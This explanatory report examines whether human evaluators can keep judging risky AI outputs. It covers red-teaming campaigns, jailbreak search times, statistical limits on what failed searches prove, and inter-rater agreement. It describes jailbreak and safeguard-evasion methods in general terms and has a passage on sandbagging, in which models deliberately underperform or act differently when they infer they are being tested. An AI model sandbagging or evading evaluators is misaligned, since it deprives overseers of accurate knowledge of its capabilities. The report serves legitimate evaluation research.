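# Whether human evaluators can judge the risk of outputs from increasingly capable AI models

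## How people judge the risk of a model's output

Large language models are AI systems that write text, including computer code, in response to requests. Most of what they write is harmless, but some of it could help a person break into a computer network or make a weapon. Developers therefore test a new model before they release it, partly by having people, called *evaluators*, read its outputs and judge whether they are dangerous, and how dangerous. Some evaluators are *domain experts*, who have professional knowledge of the relevant field, such as virology or network security. Others are crowdworkers, students or the developer's own staff.

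Testing a model for danger has two steps, and either can fail. Someone must get the model to produce a dangerous output, and an evaluator must recognise it as dangerous. Developers rely on the results to decide what to release and with what protections, so it matters whether people can keep doing both as models improve.

The usual way to obtain dangerous outputs is *red teaming*, which means testing a model by trying to make it produce harmful outputs or behaviour. The name comes from war games, in which a red team played the enemy to find the faults in a plan. Computer security adopted the practice long before AI developers did (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026, *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*). A red teamer usually has to get past the model's *safeguards*, which are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that a developer uses to stop the model from giving harmful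 help. An input that gets past them is a *jailbreak*. *Elicitation* is the wider term for getting a model to show what it can do, including what it would normally refuse. *Uplift* is how much a model improves a person's chance of doing something harmful, compared with the other tools they could use, such as a search engine.

### Why developers ask people

Much AI testing relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an agreed way of scoring the answers. Benchmarks make it easy to repeat tests and compare models, but whoever writes one must already know what to ask and what a bad answer looks like. The white paper *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason for bringing in outside testers. According to the paper, human testing helps where no reliable benchmark exists yet and where nobody has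 enough experience with a new system to know what an ideal benchmark would measure.

Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), of Microsoft's red team, write in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that safety benchmarks measure notions of harm that people already held when they wrote them. To find out whether a new, more persuasive model could run scams, the team built a demonstration and tried it. The team also found that AI models can grade other models' outputs well enough on simple matters, such as whether a response contains hate speech, but less reliably in medicine, cybersecurity or weapons-related science. In several operations, the team called in domain experts because neither its own members nor an AI model could assess the content.

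Practitioners also trust human judgement more than that of AI graders. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or use red-teaming datasets, and most held this view. They used AI graders because of the volume of material; one had run a competition that produced more than two million interactions. The basis for their trust in people is less clear. Only eight of the 22 had included any human evaluation in their own work, and most described no particular criterion for choosing evaluators. None had worked with experts from outside computer science specifically for red teaming. The large developers do more. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes OpenAI as combining automated tests with expert review, and Google as combining them with human red teaming.

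### A red-teaming campaign

OpenAI has used outside red teamers since it launched its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Ahmad and colleagues describe the red teaming as a series of campaigns, each aimed at a particular model or kind of problem.

Before choosing outside testers for a campaign, OpenAI's staff draw up hypotheses about what might go wrong, in the form "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" They base these on early test results, past policy problems and the uses they expect. OpenAI then uses the hypotheses to decide whom to invite. For GPT-4, a language model, it gave priority to natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act on its own, whereas for the image generator DALL-E 3 it focused more on misleading pictures and bias. The testers may then widen or sharpen the list of hypotheses.

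Evaluators' judgments also depend on which version of a model they can test and for how long. An early version without safeguards can reveal the model's underlying capabilities, but it tends to be awkward to use and may not show everything the finished model can do. A version with safeguards lets testers look for gaps in them. Only the released product has every protection, including the policing of user accounts, and by then the public has it too. SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses what models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. OpenAI had agreed to five, and a voluntary standard for such work puts the time an independent evaluation often needs at 20 or more.

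Testers then receive instructions. If the aim is to discover new risks, OpenAI often leaves them free to explore; more structured campaigns specify the subjects, the kind of attacker to imagine and the format for reporting. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks, and instructions that ranged from no definition of harm to long lists of categories with criteria for each. They also ran a simulation in which they produced 45 versions of the instructions from five real exercises, gave each to the same attacking AI model, and launched 22,500 attacks on five target models. Instructions that contained examples were associated with a higher *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which an attacker obtains a harmful answer, while those that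 explicitly defined the harm were associated with a lower one. Because AI models did both the attacking and the scoring, the result is only suggestive about human testers, but it is a reason to read any count of findings alongside the instructions the testers received.

Testers judge risk when they document a finding. A typical record contains the prompt and the model's response (or the whole conversation), the category of problem, a risk level (perhaps low, medium or high), and notes on how the tester arrived at that level. The notes help staff who later read the record tell whether "high" meant that the output was offensive or that it would work.

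After the campaign, OpenAI's staff compare the findings with the company's policies. They ask whether an existing policy covers the example and, if so, whether the output violates it. If no policy applies, they must decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can speak, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without anyone intending it. This was partly a fraud risk and partly a product defect, and the finding led to new protections and tests. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable.

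Finally, OpenAI turns some of the findings into automated tests that it can rerun on later versions. For DALL-E 3, it had GPT-4 generate more prompts like those testers had written, then used a GPT-4 classifier to check that the system refused or rewrote the ones that broke policy. This produces many more tests from expensive human work. However, human oversights can persist, because the next round will not include prompts based on a hazard that no tester noticed.

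### The two warnings

Ahmad and colleagues list six limitations of red teaming, the last of which is "Increase in human sophistication". They write that as models become more capable and reason better in sophisticated domains, "there will be a higher threshold for knowledge humans need to possess" to judge correctly how risky an output may be. They add that when models get better at resisting attack, "it may require more effort to 'jailbreak' them and produce commonly identifiable harms."

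Ahmad and colleagues say nothing more on the subject. They offer no data, example or citation for either sentence, and both are best read as the expectations of people who had organised such campaigns for over two years. They use "will" for the point about knowledge and "may" for the point about effort. OpenAI's summary, *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), published the same day, repeats the warning about knowledge in nearly the same words and leaves out the one about effort.

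The warnings also have different causes. Evaluators need more knowledge as models get better at reasoning, and more effort as models get better at resisting attacks, but a model can improve at one without improving at the other. Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed that the larger models in Microsoft's Phi-3 family were generally better at following instructions, which makes a model more useful but may also make it easier to jailbreak. A new model could therefore be harder to judge but easier to jailbreak than the one before it, so measuring jailbreak effort cannot settle what evaluators need to know, or vice versa.

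### Four questions behind one risk level

An evaluator who rates an output as "high risk" may be answering any of four questions:

1. Does the output break the developer's policy?
2. Is it technically correct?
3. Would it help someone do harm?
4. How bad would that harm be?

Whether an evaluator rates a response as high or low risk depends on which question they have in mind. Suppose a model answers a request for help making a chemical weapon with confident nonsense. An evaluator could rate the response "high" because it breaks policy and concerns an extremely severe harm, or "low" because it is wrong and would help nobody.

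A policy breach is the easiest to judge from the text alone, provided the policy is detailed enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues stress that the policy often needs to be very detailed, because harm, unlike an ordinary software flaw, is subjective.

Evaluators may also need to judge whether an output is correct. One practitioner told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that "jailbreaks aren't always as harmful as they seem", since a model may answer a question about bomb-making with inaccurate or fictional instructions. Practitioners were unsure whether engaging with the request was enough to make such an answer harmful, or whether the content also had to be accurate and usable. Often they may not be able to tell whether it is. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, labelled model responses by hand and observed that an annotator who can program can judge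 whether code would work, but may accept a fabricated claim about an unfamiliar country.

Even a correct answer may give no help, if a library or a search engine would have supplied the same thing. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to measure uplift as a ratio:

*U* = performance with the model ÷ performance with ordinary tools alone

If people complete 10% of a task with ordinary tools and 30% with the model's help (invented figures), *U* is 3. If they can complete none of it without the model, *U* is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a signal for the closest scrutiny. Neither completion rate appears in the output that an evaluator reads. Vaccaro and colleagues criticize red-teaming exercises for ending as soon as harmful content turns up, without checking whether anyone could use it. One substitute for measuring the rates is expert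 opinion. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how domain experts tried their own biological scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, one that will answer any request. The experts scored how much the model could help someone like themselves and how much it could help a novice. OpenAI keeps this exercise separate from red teaming, a term it reserves there for stress-testing safeguards. The scores are informed guesses about uplift, and nobody in the exercise observed a novice attempting the task.

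Severity depends on circumstances that the text may not reveal. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the same model carries far more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing. They also think a harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user stumbles on it than when an attacker has worked to extract it. Severity can also change how evaluators treat correctness. In their own labels, Wan and colleagues counted an answer with steps for making weapons or hacking as harmful even if the steps would not work, but counted fake news as harmful only if it could plausibly do damage.

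Researchers do not always say whether they are measuring a model's compliance with an instruction or the harm its output could cause. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that 23 gave no definition of harmfulness and only five developed their own. Many of the rest took a definition from an earlier dataset or left it to an automated grader. Wan and colleagues treat compliance and harmful consequences as separate, but an attack success rate may measure either or a mixture of the two. If a paper reports that 5% of attacks succeeded, readers cannot tell from that figure whether 5% of the answers would have helped anyone cause harm.

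### Fewer findings and fewer hazards

Some simple arithmetic shows how the two warnings combine. Suppose that a model is capable of producing a certain number of distinct dangerous outputs, or hazards. Testers obtain some fraction of them. Evaluators then recognise some fraction of those obtained, which is the *recognition rate*. A hazard enters the record only if both things happen, so that

share of hazards recorded = probability of elicitation × recognition rate

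In an invented example, evaluators have a 0.5 probability of eliciting each of a model's hazards and a 0.6 probability of recognizing a hazard once they have elicited it, so they record 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of the hazards. The model's successor is harder to jailbreak and its outputs are harder to judge, so the probabilities fall to 0.25 and 0.4, and the share recorded falls to 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10. If each model has 100 hazards, evaluators would be expected to record 30 for the first model and 10 for its successor.

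| Invented figures | Earlier model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards the model can produce | 100 | 100 |
| Obtained by testers | 50 | 25 |
| Recognised and recorded | 30 | 10 |
| Obtained but not recognised | 20 | 15 |
| Never obtained | 50 | 75 |

Recorded findings fall by two thirds, from 30 to 10, although the number of hazards has not changed. If the successor had 200 hazards, twice as many as the earlier model, red teamers would record 20, which would still look like an improvement. It would need 300 hazards to bring the count back to 30. A fall in findings therefore need not mean fewer hazards, and a developer who wants to interpret it has to estimate the two factors separately. Giving red teamers more time may raise the first factor but will do little for the second.

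The model does not account for false alarms, in which evaluators record a harmless output as dangerous. It also uses a single average recognition rate, but the hazards that are hardest to extract may well be the hardest to recognise. If so, a rate measured on easy examples would overstate how often evaluators recognise hazards.

More importantly, whatever hinders the testers also hinders real attackers. The 75 hazards that nobody obtained from the successor are less of a threat if criminals cannot obtain them either. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly describe the aim of security work as raising the cost of an attack beyond what the attacker stands to gain. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) bases its argument for releasing a model on this idea. The developer records how many harmful requests each red teamer fulfils in a given time, and uses the resulting curves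 to estimate the barrier that a real misuser would face.

The strength of this reasoning depends on how closely the red team resembles the attackers. A determined attacker may put in much more effort than a tester, which is why *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends giving red teams extra advantages. It also says that red teaming can measure how hard a dangerous capability is to reach, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. The difficulty provides even less protection when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical values that make the model work, because attackers can then retrain it. OpenAI retrained its open-weight model gpt-oss in this way to estimate the worst case before releasing it. A low recognition rate provides hardly any reassurance of this kind, because an evaluator's failure to see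 the danger in an output doesn't make the output less useful to an attacker who obtains it, though an attacker who knows little about the field may also fail to see its use.

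## The growing effort needed to obtain a harmful output

The UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation that has evaluated leading AI systems since November 2023, measures how much work a jailbreak takes. Its staff work with the companies that build the systems, posing as attackers and trying to get past the safeguards. They look for a *universal jailbreak*, one that works across a category of harmful requests, and record how long an expert takes to find it. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares tests of two leading systems released six months apart, both using requests about biological misuse. An expert took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier system and over 7 hours for the later one.

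The institute looks for universal jailbreaks, methods that keep yielding accurate answers, because a single bad answer is seldom enough to do serious harm. Xander Davies explains in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that harmful projects take many exchanges with a model. Davies's team at the institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. It has also found and reported attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5 and on Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are separate models that monitor conversations as they happen. The institute's figures cover systems released up to October 2025, and newer ones may take more or less time to jailbreak.

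On the earlier system, the expert found and applied a weakness that was already public, whereas the later system required a new jailbreak. The 10 minutes therefore excludes the work of discovering that weakness. If someone published the jailbreak that took 7 hours to develop, other attackers might also need only minutes until the developer fixed the fault. The institute's experts are also unusually skilled, and the institute expects that a novice would take far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric" and would like a better one.

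A comparison of two systems is also weak evidence of a trend. The search took 10 minutes on the earlier system and 7 hours on the later one, which is 42 times as long. If both systems had been equally hard to break, with the same constant chance of success in every minute of searching, the later search would still have taken at least 42 times as long about 2% of the time. Luck is thus an unlikely explanation, but the institute offers the pair as an example of progress and did not draw it at random. It also doesn't say whether the same company made both systems.

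Even so, a change of this size affects how long a red-teaming exercise needs to be. Feffer and colleagues found exercises with time limits as short as thirty minutes. If finding a jailbreak takes 10 minutes on average, and the chance of success stays constant over time, a tester has a 95% chance of finding one in half an hour. If it takes 7 hours on average, the chance is 7%. Over two working weeks, success is close to certain in both cases. An exercise that was long enough for one system may therefore find almost nothing in the next, even if the next has just as many hazards behind its safeguards.

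### Where the extra hours go

The effort needed to obtain a harmful output has grown unevenly across harms, companies and ways of accessing a model. The table gives the three comparisons for which the UK AI Security Institute or Davies has published times.

| Comparison | Shorter search | Longer search |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | About 10 minutes (earlier system) | Over 7 hours (later system) |
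| One model, different kinds of harm | About 10 minutes (other harms) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Recent models from different companies, biological misuse | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The effort needed to obtain harmful output from a single model varies by kind of harm, largely because of the developer's choices. Companies have built monitoring models that cover only particular subjects and don't stop requests about others. Some subjects are also easier to defend. According to the UK AI Security Institute, a company can block a category of requests more freely if it has few legitimate uses. Protection can be uneven even within a category, and the institute's testers found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

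Ahmad and colleagues warned that "commonly identifiable harms" might take more effort to produce, but on the model in the table testers could still reach harms outside biology in about 10 minutes. Biological misuse, which an evaluator is likely to need specialist knowledge to judge, took 5 hours. A campaign with little time will therefore tend to collect hazards that are quick to produce and easy to recognize. Davies mentions a related source of confusion, in which a developer's documentation describes a model as very robust and within days people post toxic outputs from it online. The description can still be accurate, because the robustness claim and the toxic outputs concern different requests.

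Attackers have far more freedom with open-weight models, because they can retrain the model and switch off any monitoring model, and the developer cannot patch a copy that someone else controls. The UK AI Security Institute found that attacks on these models took about as little time as attacks on the less well defended closed ones. It also cited outside estimates that open models lagged behind proprietary ones by four to eight months. If that lag holds, safeguards that take several hours to break on a leading closed system protect a given capability only temporarily, because an attacker can later look for it in an open model with no working safeguards. The institute still sees value in the delay, since governments and companies can use the time to prepare.

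### Whether smarter models are harder to jailbreak

A model that understands more should also be better at detecting attempts to misuse it. Davies recalls that some people therefore expected jailbreaks to stop working once models became capable enough. If they were right, evaluators could use the next model's capability to predict how much effort they will need to obtain a harmful output.

Some support for this expectation comes from experiments in which AI models attacked other AI models. Researchers tested more than 500 pairs of attacker and target, using attacks that mimicked the way human red teamers work. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The researchers measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and defined the capability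 gap as

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(*s*) = ln(*s* / (1 − *s*))

The logit stretches the scale near the top, where a few extra points are hard to gain. A rise from 0.50 to 0.55 adds 0.20 to the logit, while a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 0.75. The fitted line has a slope of 1.73 and an intercept of −0.79:

logit(attack success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

Applying the line to people requires giving them a score. A human red teamer who scores 0.898 and faces an equally capable target has a gap of zero, so the logit of the success rate is −0.79 and the rate is about 31%. Against a target that scores 0.95, the gap is 2.18 − 2.94 = −0.77, which gives a logit of −2.12 and a success rate of about 11%. Against a target that scores 0.98, the rate would be about 2%. The same person would succeed half the time against a target that scores about 0.85.

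The "human" in this calculation is an AI attacker with a human's assumed test score, because no people carried out attacks in these experiments. People may do better or worse than such an attacker. They can spend days on one system, use weaknesses that others have published and work in teams, and an exam doesn't measure any of this. The researchers also found that attack success correlated particularly with high scores on the social science questions, which suggests that skill at persuasion may matter more than overall knowledge. A single score across all subjects could then give a badly wrong estimate of a person's ability as an attacker.

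In data from human attackers, a model's general capability was only weakly related to its robustness. The UK AI Security Institute and the company Gray Swan AI ran a public competition in which people attacked AI agents, which are models that can take actions as well as answer questions. The institute calculated the average success rate of a selection of the attacks against each model and compared it with the model's score on GPQA, another test of general capability. The R² was 0.097, meaning that a linear relationship with GPQA score accounts for under 10% of the variation in robustness. For the AI attackers, the corresponding figure was 0.83. Davies acknowledges that more capable models tended to be slightly more robust in the competition, but considers this trend small beside the fortyfold change in search time.

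The two results are less contradictory than they appear. In the AI experiments both the attacker and the target varied, and part of the good fit presumably arises because strong attackers beat weak ones. The competition compared models by their own capability and did not measure the attackers' capability. It also included models from companies that had invested very different amounts in safety, which scatters the points around any line. R² also depends on the range of models in a data set, and a narrow range lowers it even when the underlying relationship is strong.

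*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines whether, and under what conditions, an attack success rate can measure a system's safety. The rate depends on who attacked, which requests they used, and what the scorer counted as success, so a difference between two rates may not reflect a difference between the models.

Still, the competition results are a reason not to use the fitted line to forecast how well human attackers will do. For an attacker that scores 0.898, the line predicts a success rate of 91% against a target that scores 0.60 and 49% against one that scores 0.85. If human attackers followed the line, their success rate should fall clearly across models spanning such a range, but in the competition it fell only slightly. The AI experiments are a better guide to automated red teaming. They suggest that a developer who keeps using the same attacking model will find fewer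 and fewer weaknesses as its targets improve, and will need to upgrade the attacker to keep up. People could face the same problem once models are far more capable than they are, but so far the evidence for that is an extrapolation.

Davies and the UK AI Security Institute both attribute the improvement in safeguards mainly to the effort that companies put in, though neither gives a measure of investment that could be compared with robustness. The best evidence for their view is the model that took 5 hours to break for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harms. Since its general capability was the same in both tests, only the developer's decision to protect one subject can explain the difference. The institute adds that a more capable system may even be easier to attack if its defences don't keep up, for instance because a weaker monitoring model cannot follow what it is doing. An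 evaluator estimating how many hours a new system will take to break should therefore ask what the developer has built around the model, and for which harms, before looking at its benchmark scores.

### What a failed search proves

The institute's testers have always eventually obtained a harmful output. As safeguards improve, more searches may fail to find one, and a developer will want to treat that as evidence that the system is safe.

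Suppose that red teamers work for *n* hours, that each hour has the same chance *p* of producing a universal jailbreak, and that what happens in one hour has no effect on any other. The chance that they find nothing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high value of *p* would make a long run of failures surprising, so one can ask how large *p* could be before the chance of such a run falls below 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for a small *p* gives

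*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

This is the *rule of three*, which statisticians have used since the 1980s to interpret medical studies in which no patient had a given side effect. After 3,000 hours of searching without finding a jailbreak, the 95% upper bound on *p* is one jailbreak per 1,000 hours. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the search can't establish that. At the upper bound, attackers who spend a total of 1,000 hours have a 63% chance of finding at least one jailbreak, and a popular product could easily attract that many hours of attempts. To lower the bound to one per 10,000 hours, the developer would have to pay for 30,000 hours of searching, or about 15 people working full-time for a year.

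*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to benchmarks of harmful requests. The table shows the chance that a model which produces harmful outputs at the rate in the left-hand column will pass such a benchmark without producing any.

| True rate of harmful outputs | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
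| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100. A clean result on either is good evidence that a model fails less than once in a hundred prompts, but poor evidence that it doesn't fail once in ten thousand. Such rare failures may matter more if they involve help with a weapon.

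Kaur also calculates how much a test with no harmful outputs should change an evaluator's mind. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to produce harmful outputs at a rate of 1 in 100 or 1 in 200. After 520 prompts with no harmful output, the probability of the higher rate drops from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result only reduces it to about 43%. When failures are common, even a test that finds one harmful output can be reassuring. At 1 in 100, the evaluator would expect about five harmful outputs from 520 prompts, and at 1 in 200, two or three, so finding only one makes the lower rate more likely.

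An evaluator may want to know whether a model can produce a certain dangerous output at all, rather than how often it fails. Obtaining the output once is nearly conclusive if a second tester can reproduce it. Failing to obtain it is very weak evidence that the model can't produce it, because a model that can would usually pass the test too. Universal jailbreaks raise a similar difficulty, since an attacker needs only one that works and can then reuse it.

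### Why hours are not equal trials

The rule of three requires trials that are independent and alike. Hours of red teaming don't meet either condition, because testers use what they learn from one attempt in the next. Kaur therefore argues that a whole campaign should count as one trial. Under this definition, an expert who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the previous reply, has carried out a single trial. A second trial requires someone else to start from the beginning without seeing what the first person learned.

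The choice of unit can change the conclusion. If 60 people each spend 50 hours working alone and none finds a universal jailbreak, there are 60 trials in 3,000 hours. The upper bound, at 95% confidence, on the chance that another such person would succeed in 50 hours is about 5%, which is equivalent to the earlier bound of one jailbreak per 1,000 hours. But if one team spends the 3,000 hours and shares everything it learns, there is only one trial. The result then provides almost no reassurance, because the upper bound on the chance that a different team of the same kind would succeed is 95%.

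Most exercises fall somewhere in between. People who work separately may still have read the same papers and begin with the same ideas, so that when one of them fails the others are more likely to fail too. Survey statisticians correct for such similarity with a *design effect*,

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of observations in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between them. If each person's 50 hours form a group with a correlation of just 0.1, the design effect is 5.9. The 3,000 hours then carry roughly as much information as 500 independent ones, and the bound rises from one jailbreak per 1,000 hours to about one per 170. Kaur regards this correction as a rough guide and recommends models that represent the correlation directly.

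An average over all testers is also a poor guide to what the best attackers can do. If novices contributed 2,900 of the hours and experts only 100, the bound for experts is 3 / 100, or one jailbreak in about 33 hours. The testers' methods must also resemble those of real attackers, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this. A bound also doesn't stay valid indefinitely. Davies reports that over two years the institute's team answered each improvement in defences with more sophisticated attacks, and nobody can tell how well a new approach will work from hours of testing done before anyone thought of it.

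Published results often leave out the details that a reader would need to make these corrections. Kaur discusses the documentation for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, which reports that four of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. If each prompt counts as one trial, the true rate probably lies between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to every prompt, or 1,640 in total, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, which matters most to users because they receive individual responses.

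### When failure is informative

The strength of a failed search as evidence of safety also depends on whether the red team would have succeeded against a vulnerable model. Kaur recommends a *positive control*, a model known to have the dangerous capability or weakness. The red team attacks it in the same way as the target, and the developer reports how often the team succeeds. A team that regularly fails on the control will probably fail on the target whether or not the target is safe.

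The team must also be less likely to succeed against acceptable systems than against weak ones. In an example Kaur invented, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, an evaluator who began with even odds should now put the probability that the model is unsafe at 10%. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a model failure that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, a failed campaign would reduce the probability only to 40%, and five in a row would provide less evidence than one in the original example.

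The UK AI Security Institute has broken every system it has tested, so another success doesn't help anyone tell strong safeguards from weak ones. The time it took to break each system does help. Suppose again that one system takes an average of 10 minutes to break and another takes 7 hours, with the chance of success staying constant over time. An attempt that stops after one hour will succeed more than 99% of the time against the weaker system and 13% of the time against the stronger one. For a team this skilled, testing whether it can break a system within a fixed time is far more useful than testing whether it can break it at all.

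These rates are hard to estimate because the developer has to assume that the control resembles the target, and has to define an acceptable model before measuring how often the team breaks one. Kaur's percentages are illustrative and do not come from an actual campaign. Even so, if a developer reports a failed search without saying how the same team did on a system known to be weak, readers have little basis for interpreting the failure.

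### Testing with safeguards off and on

If a tester asks a protected model for dangerous help and gets none, the model may lack the knowledge, or its safeguards may have held. The difference matters because a jailbreak makes a model more dangerous only if the model has the knowledge. Testers can't tell which explanation is right with the safeguards on unless they manage to break through, so evaluators measure capability with the safeguards off. They then turn the safeguards back on to measure robustness, which is how hard it would be for an attacker to reach that capability in the product the public will use.

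Measuring only capability or only robustness would be misleading. Capability results from a model without safeguards overstate the danger of a product that takes experts days to break. Robustness results can make a model look risky even if it would produce only harmless nonsense without its safeguards, or safe because the safeguards happened to hold during the test. The UK AI Security Institute found that its universal jailbreaks extracted information nearly as accurate as a similarly capable model gives without safeguards. Testing with the safeguards off therefore gives a fair estimate of what a successful attacker would obtain, though whether that information would be useful to the attacker has to be assessed separately.

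Evaluators can avoid the growing effort of jailbreaking by testing a model with its safeguards off. The domain experts who tried biological scenarios on OpenAI's "helpful-only" model did not have to spend hours on a jailbreak before they had something to judge. A developer can give other evaluators the same kind of access, which makes them more likely to obtain each hazardous output without making the product any easier to attack. Evaluators who can reach only the public version must first get past its safeguards, and have less time to examine the model itself as this takes longer.

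Even without safeguards, a model may need suitable instructions and tools before evaluators can see what it can do. The software that supplies them is called a *scaffold*. The UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model on a set of cybersecurity tasks, and the model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. To succeed on a quarter of the tasks, the model had to process only about 13% as much text with the institute's best scaffold as with an ordinary one. The institute concludes that its evaluations may underestimate what models can do in cybersecurity, because someone with more time or better ideas could build a better scaffold.

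Models might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The UK AI Security Institute confirmed that models can do this subtly when told to, but had not found any doing so unprompted during its tests. Its detection methods worked less well on a larger model with a complex task, partly because deliberate failures are hard to tell from genuine mistakes. Positive controls offer only limited protection against sandbagging. As Kaur points out, if the target behaves differently because it has inferred that it is in a test, the team's success rate on the control will overstate how much the team's failure on the target proves.

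## How far evaluators agree on what is harmful

Evaluators need no special knowledge to judge many outputs, since most adults can form a view of an insult, a threat or a racist joke. Researchers usually have no answer key for such judgements, so they give the same outputs to several evaluators and measure how far they agree. The results provide a baseline for harder cases, such as outputs about virology or network security, where evaluators may disagree for the same reasons and may also not know enough to judge.

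### Measuring agreement

When harmful outputs are rare, the percentage of outputs on which two evaluators agree can be misleading. Suppose two evaluators read 1,000 outputs, each flags 100 as harmful, and they give the same verdict on 900. If each had flagged 100 at random, they would still have agreed on about 820: 10 that both flagged and 810 that both passed. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by comparing the agreement above chance with the most that was possible:

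κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the example, the 900 agreed verdicts consist of 850 outputs that neither evaluator flagged and 50 that both did. When one evaluator calls an output harmful, the other agrees only half the time.

Kappa also depends on how common harmful outputs are. If each evaluator had flagged half of the outputs and they had still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. A model that rarely produces harmful outputs therefore tends to yield a lower kappa than one that often does, even if the evaluators are equally careful with both.

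Fleiss's kappa similarly measures agreement among more than two evaluators. Krippendorff's alpha also works for groups, and it can count neighbouring points on a scale as partial agreement. Agreement varies widely from task to task. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) lists public datasets with values from 0.09 to 0.94.

### Agreement on harm

In an early Anthropic study of red teaming, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 American crowdworkers tried to make chatbots say harmful things and rated their own success from 0 to 4. Three other people then rated each of 1,000 of these conversations on the same scale. Agreement among the original crowdworker and the three reviewers, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted ratings of 3 and 4 as success and anything lower as failure, and to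 0.55 when they also left out the original crowdworker's rating. They describe this as "poor to fair agreement".

The rise from 0.32 to 0.49 suggests that a good part of the disagreement was about degree. The instructions may explain some of the rest, because Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined. They also asked how successful the attack was, which is slightly different from how dangerous the output was. For example, some of the chatbots' answers contained home addresses that appeared to be invented, and a reviewer could reasonably judge such an attack successful or unsuccessful. Attacks aimed at nonviolent misconduct, such as lying and cheating, succeeded relatively often, and the researchers suggest that these attacks may be subtler than the other common kinds.

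DICES, a dataset from Google Research and two British universities, has far more evaluators per conversation. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the United States, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity as far as recruitment allowed. Each judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. The most common subjects were race (about 22% of conversations), politics (14%) and gender (10%). Aroyo and colleagues discarded the ratings of 19 people who had answered suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation. Just over 60% of these ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

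Trust-and-safety experts at the company had also labelled each conversation, with one expert giving a label and a pool of five checking it. The majority of the crowd disagreed with the experts on 34% of conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe", while the reverse happened in only 4%. Aroyo and colleagues chose the conversations so that about half already carried an unsafe label. If that proportion holds for the expert labels, the crowd's majority identified only about 40% of the conversations that the experts considered unsafe. This is more surprising because a single "yes" to any of 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and policy counted as an unsafe rating from that evaluator.

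Later studies report higher agreement. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated the harmfulness of four models' responses to prompts with and without images. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.799 overall, but it ranged from 0.818 for GPT-4o to 0.534 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Evaluators most often disagreed about whether a response was a complete refusal or a harmless reply. These are the two lowest points on the scale, and the difference between them has little bearing on risk.

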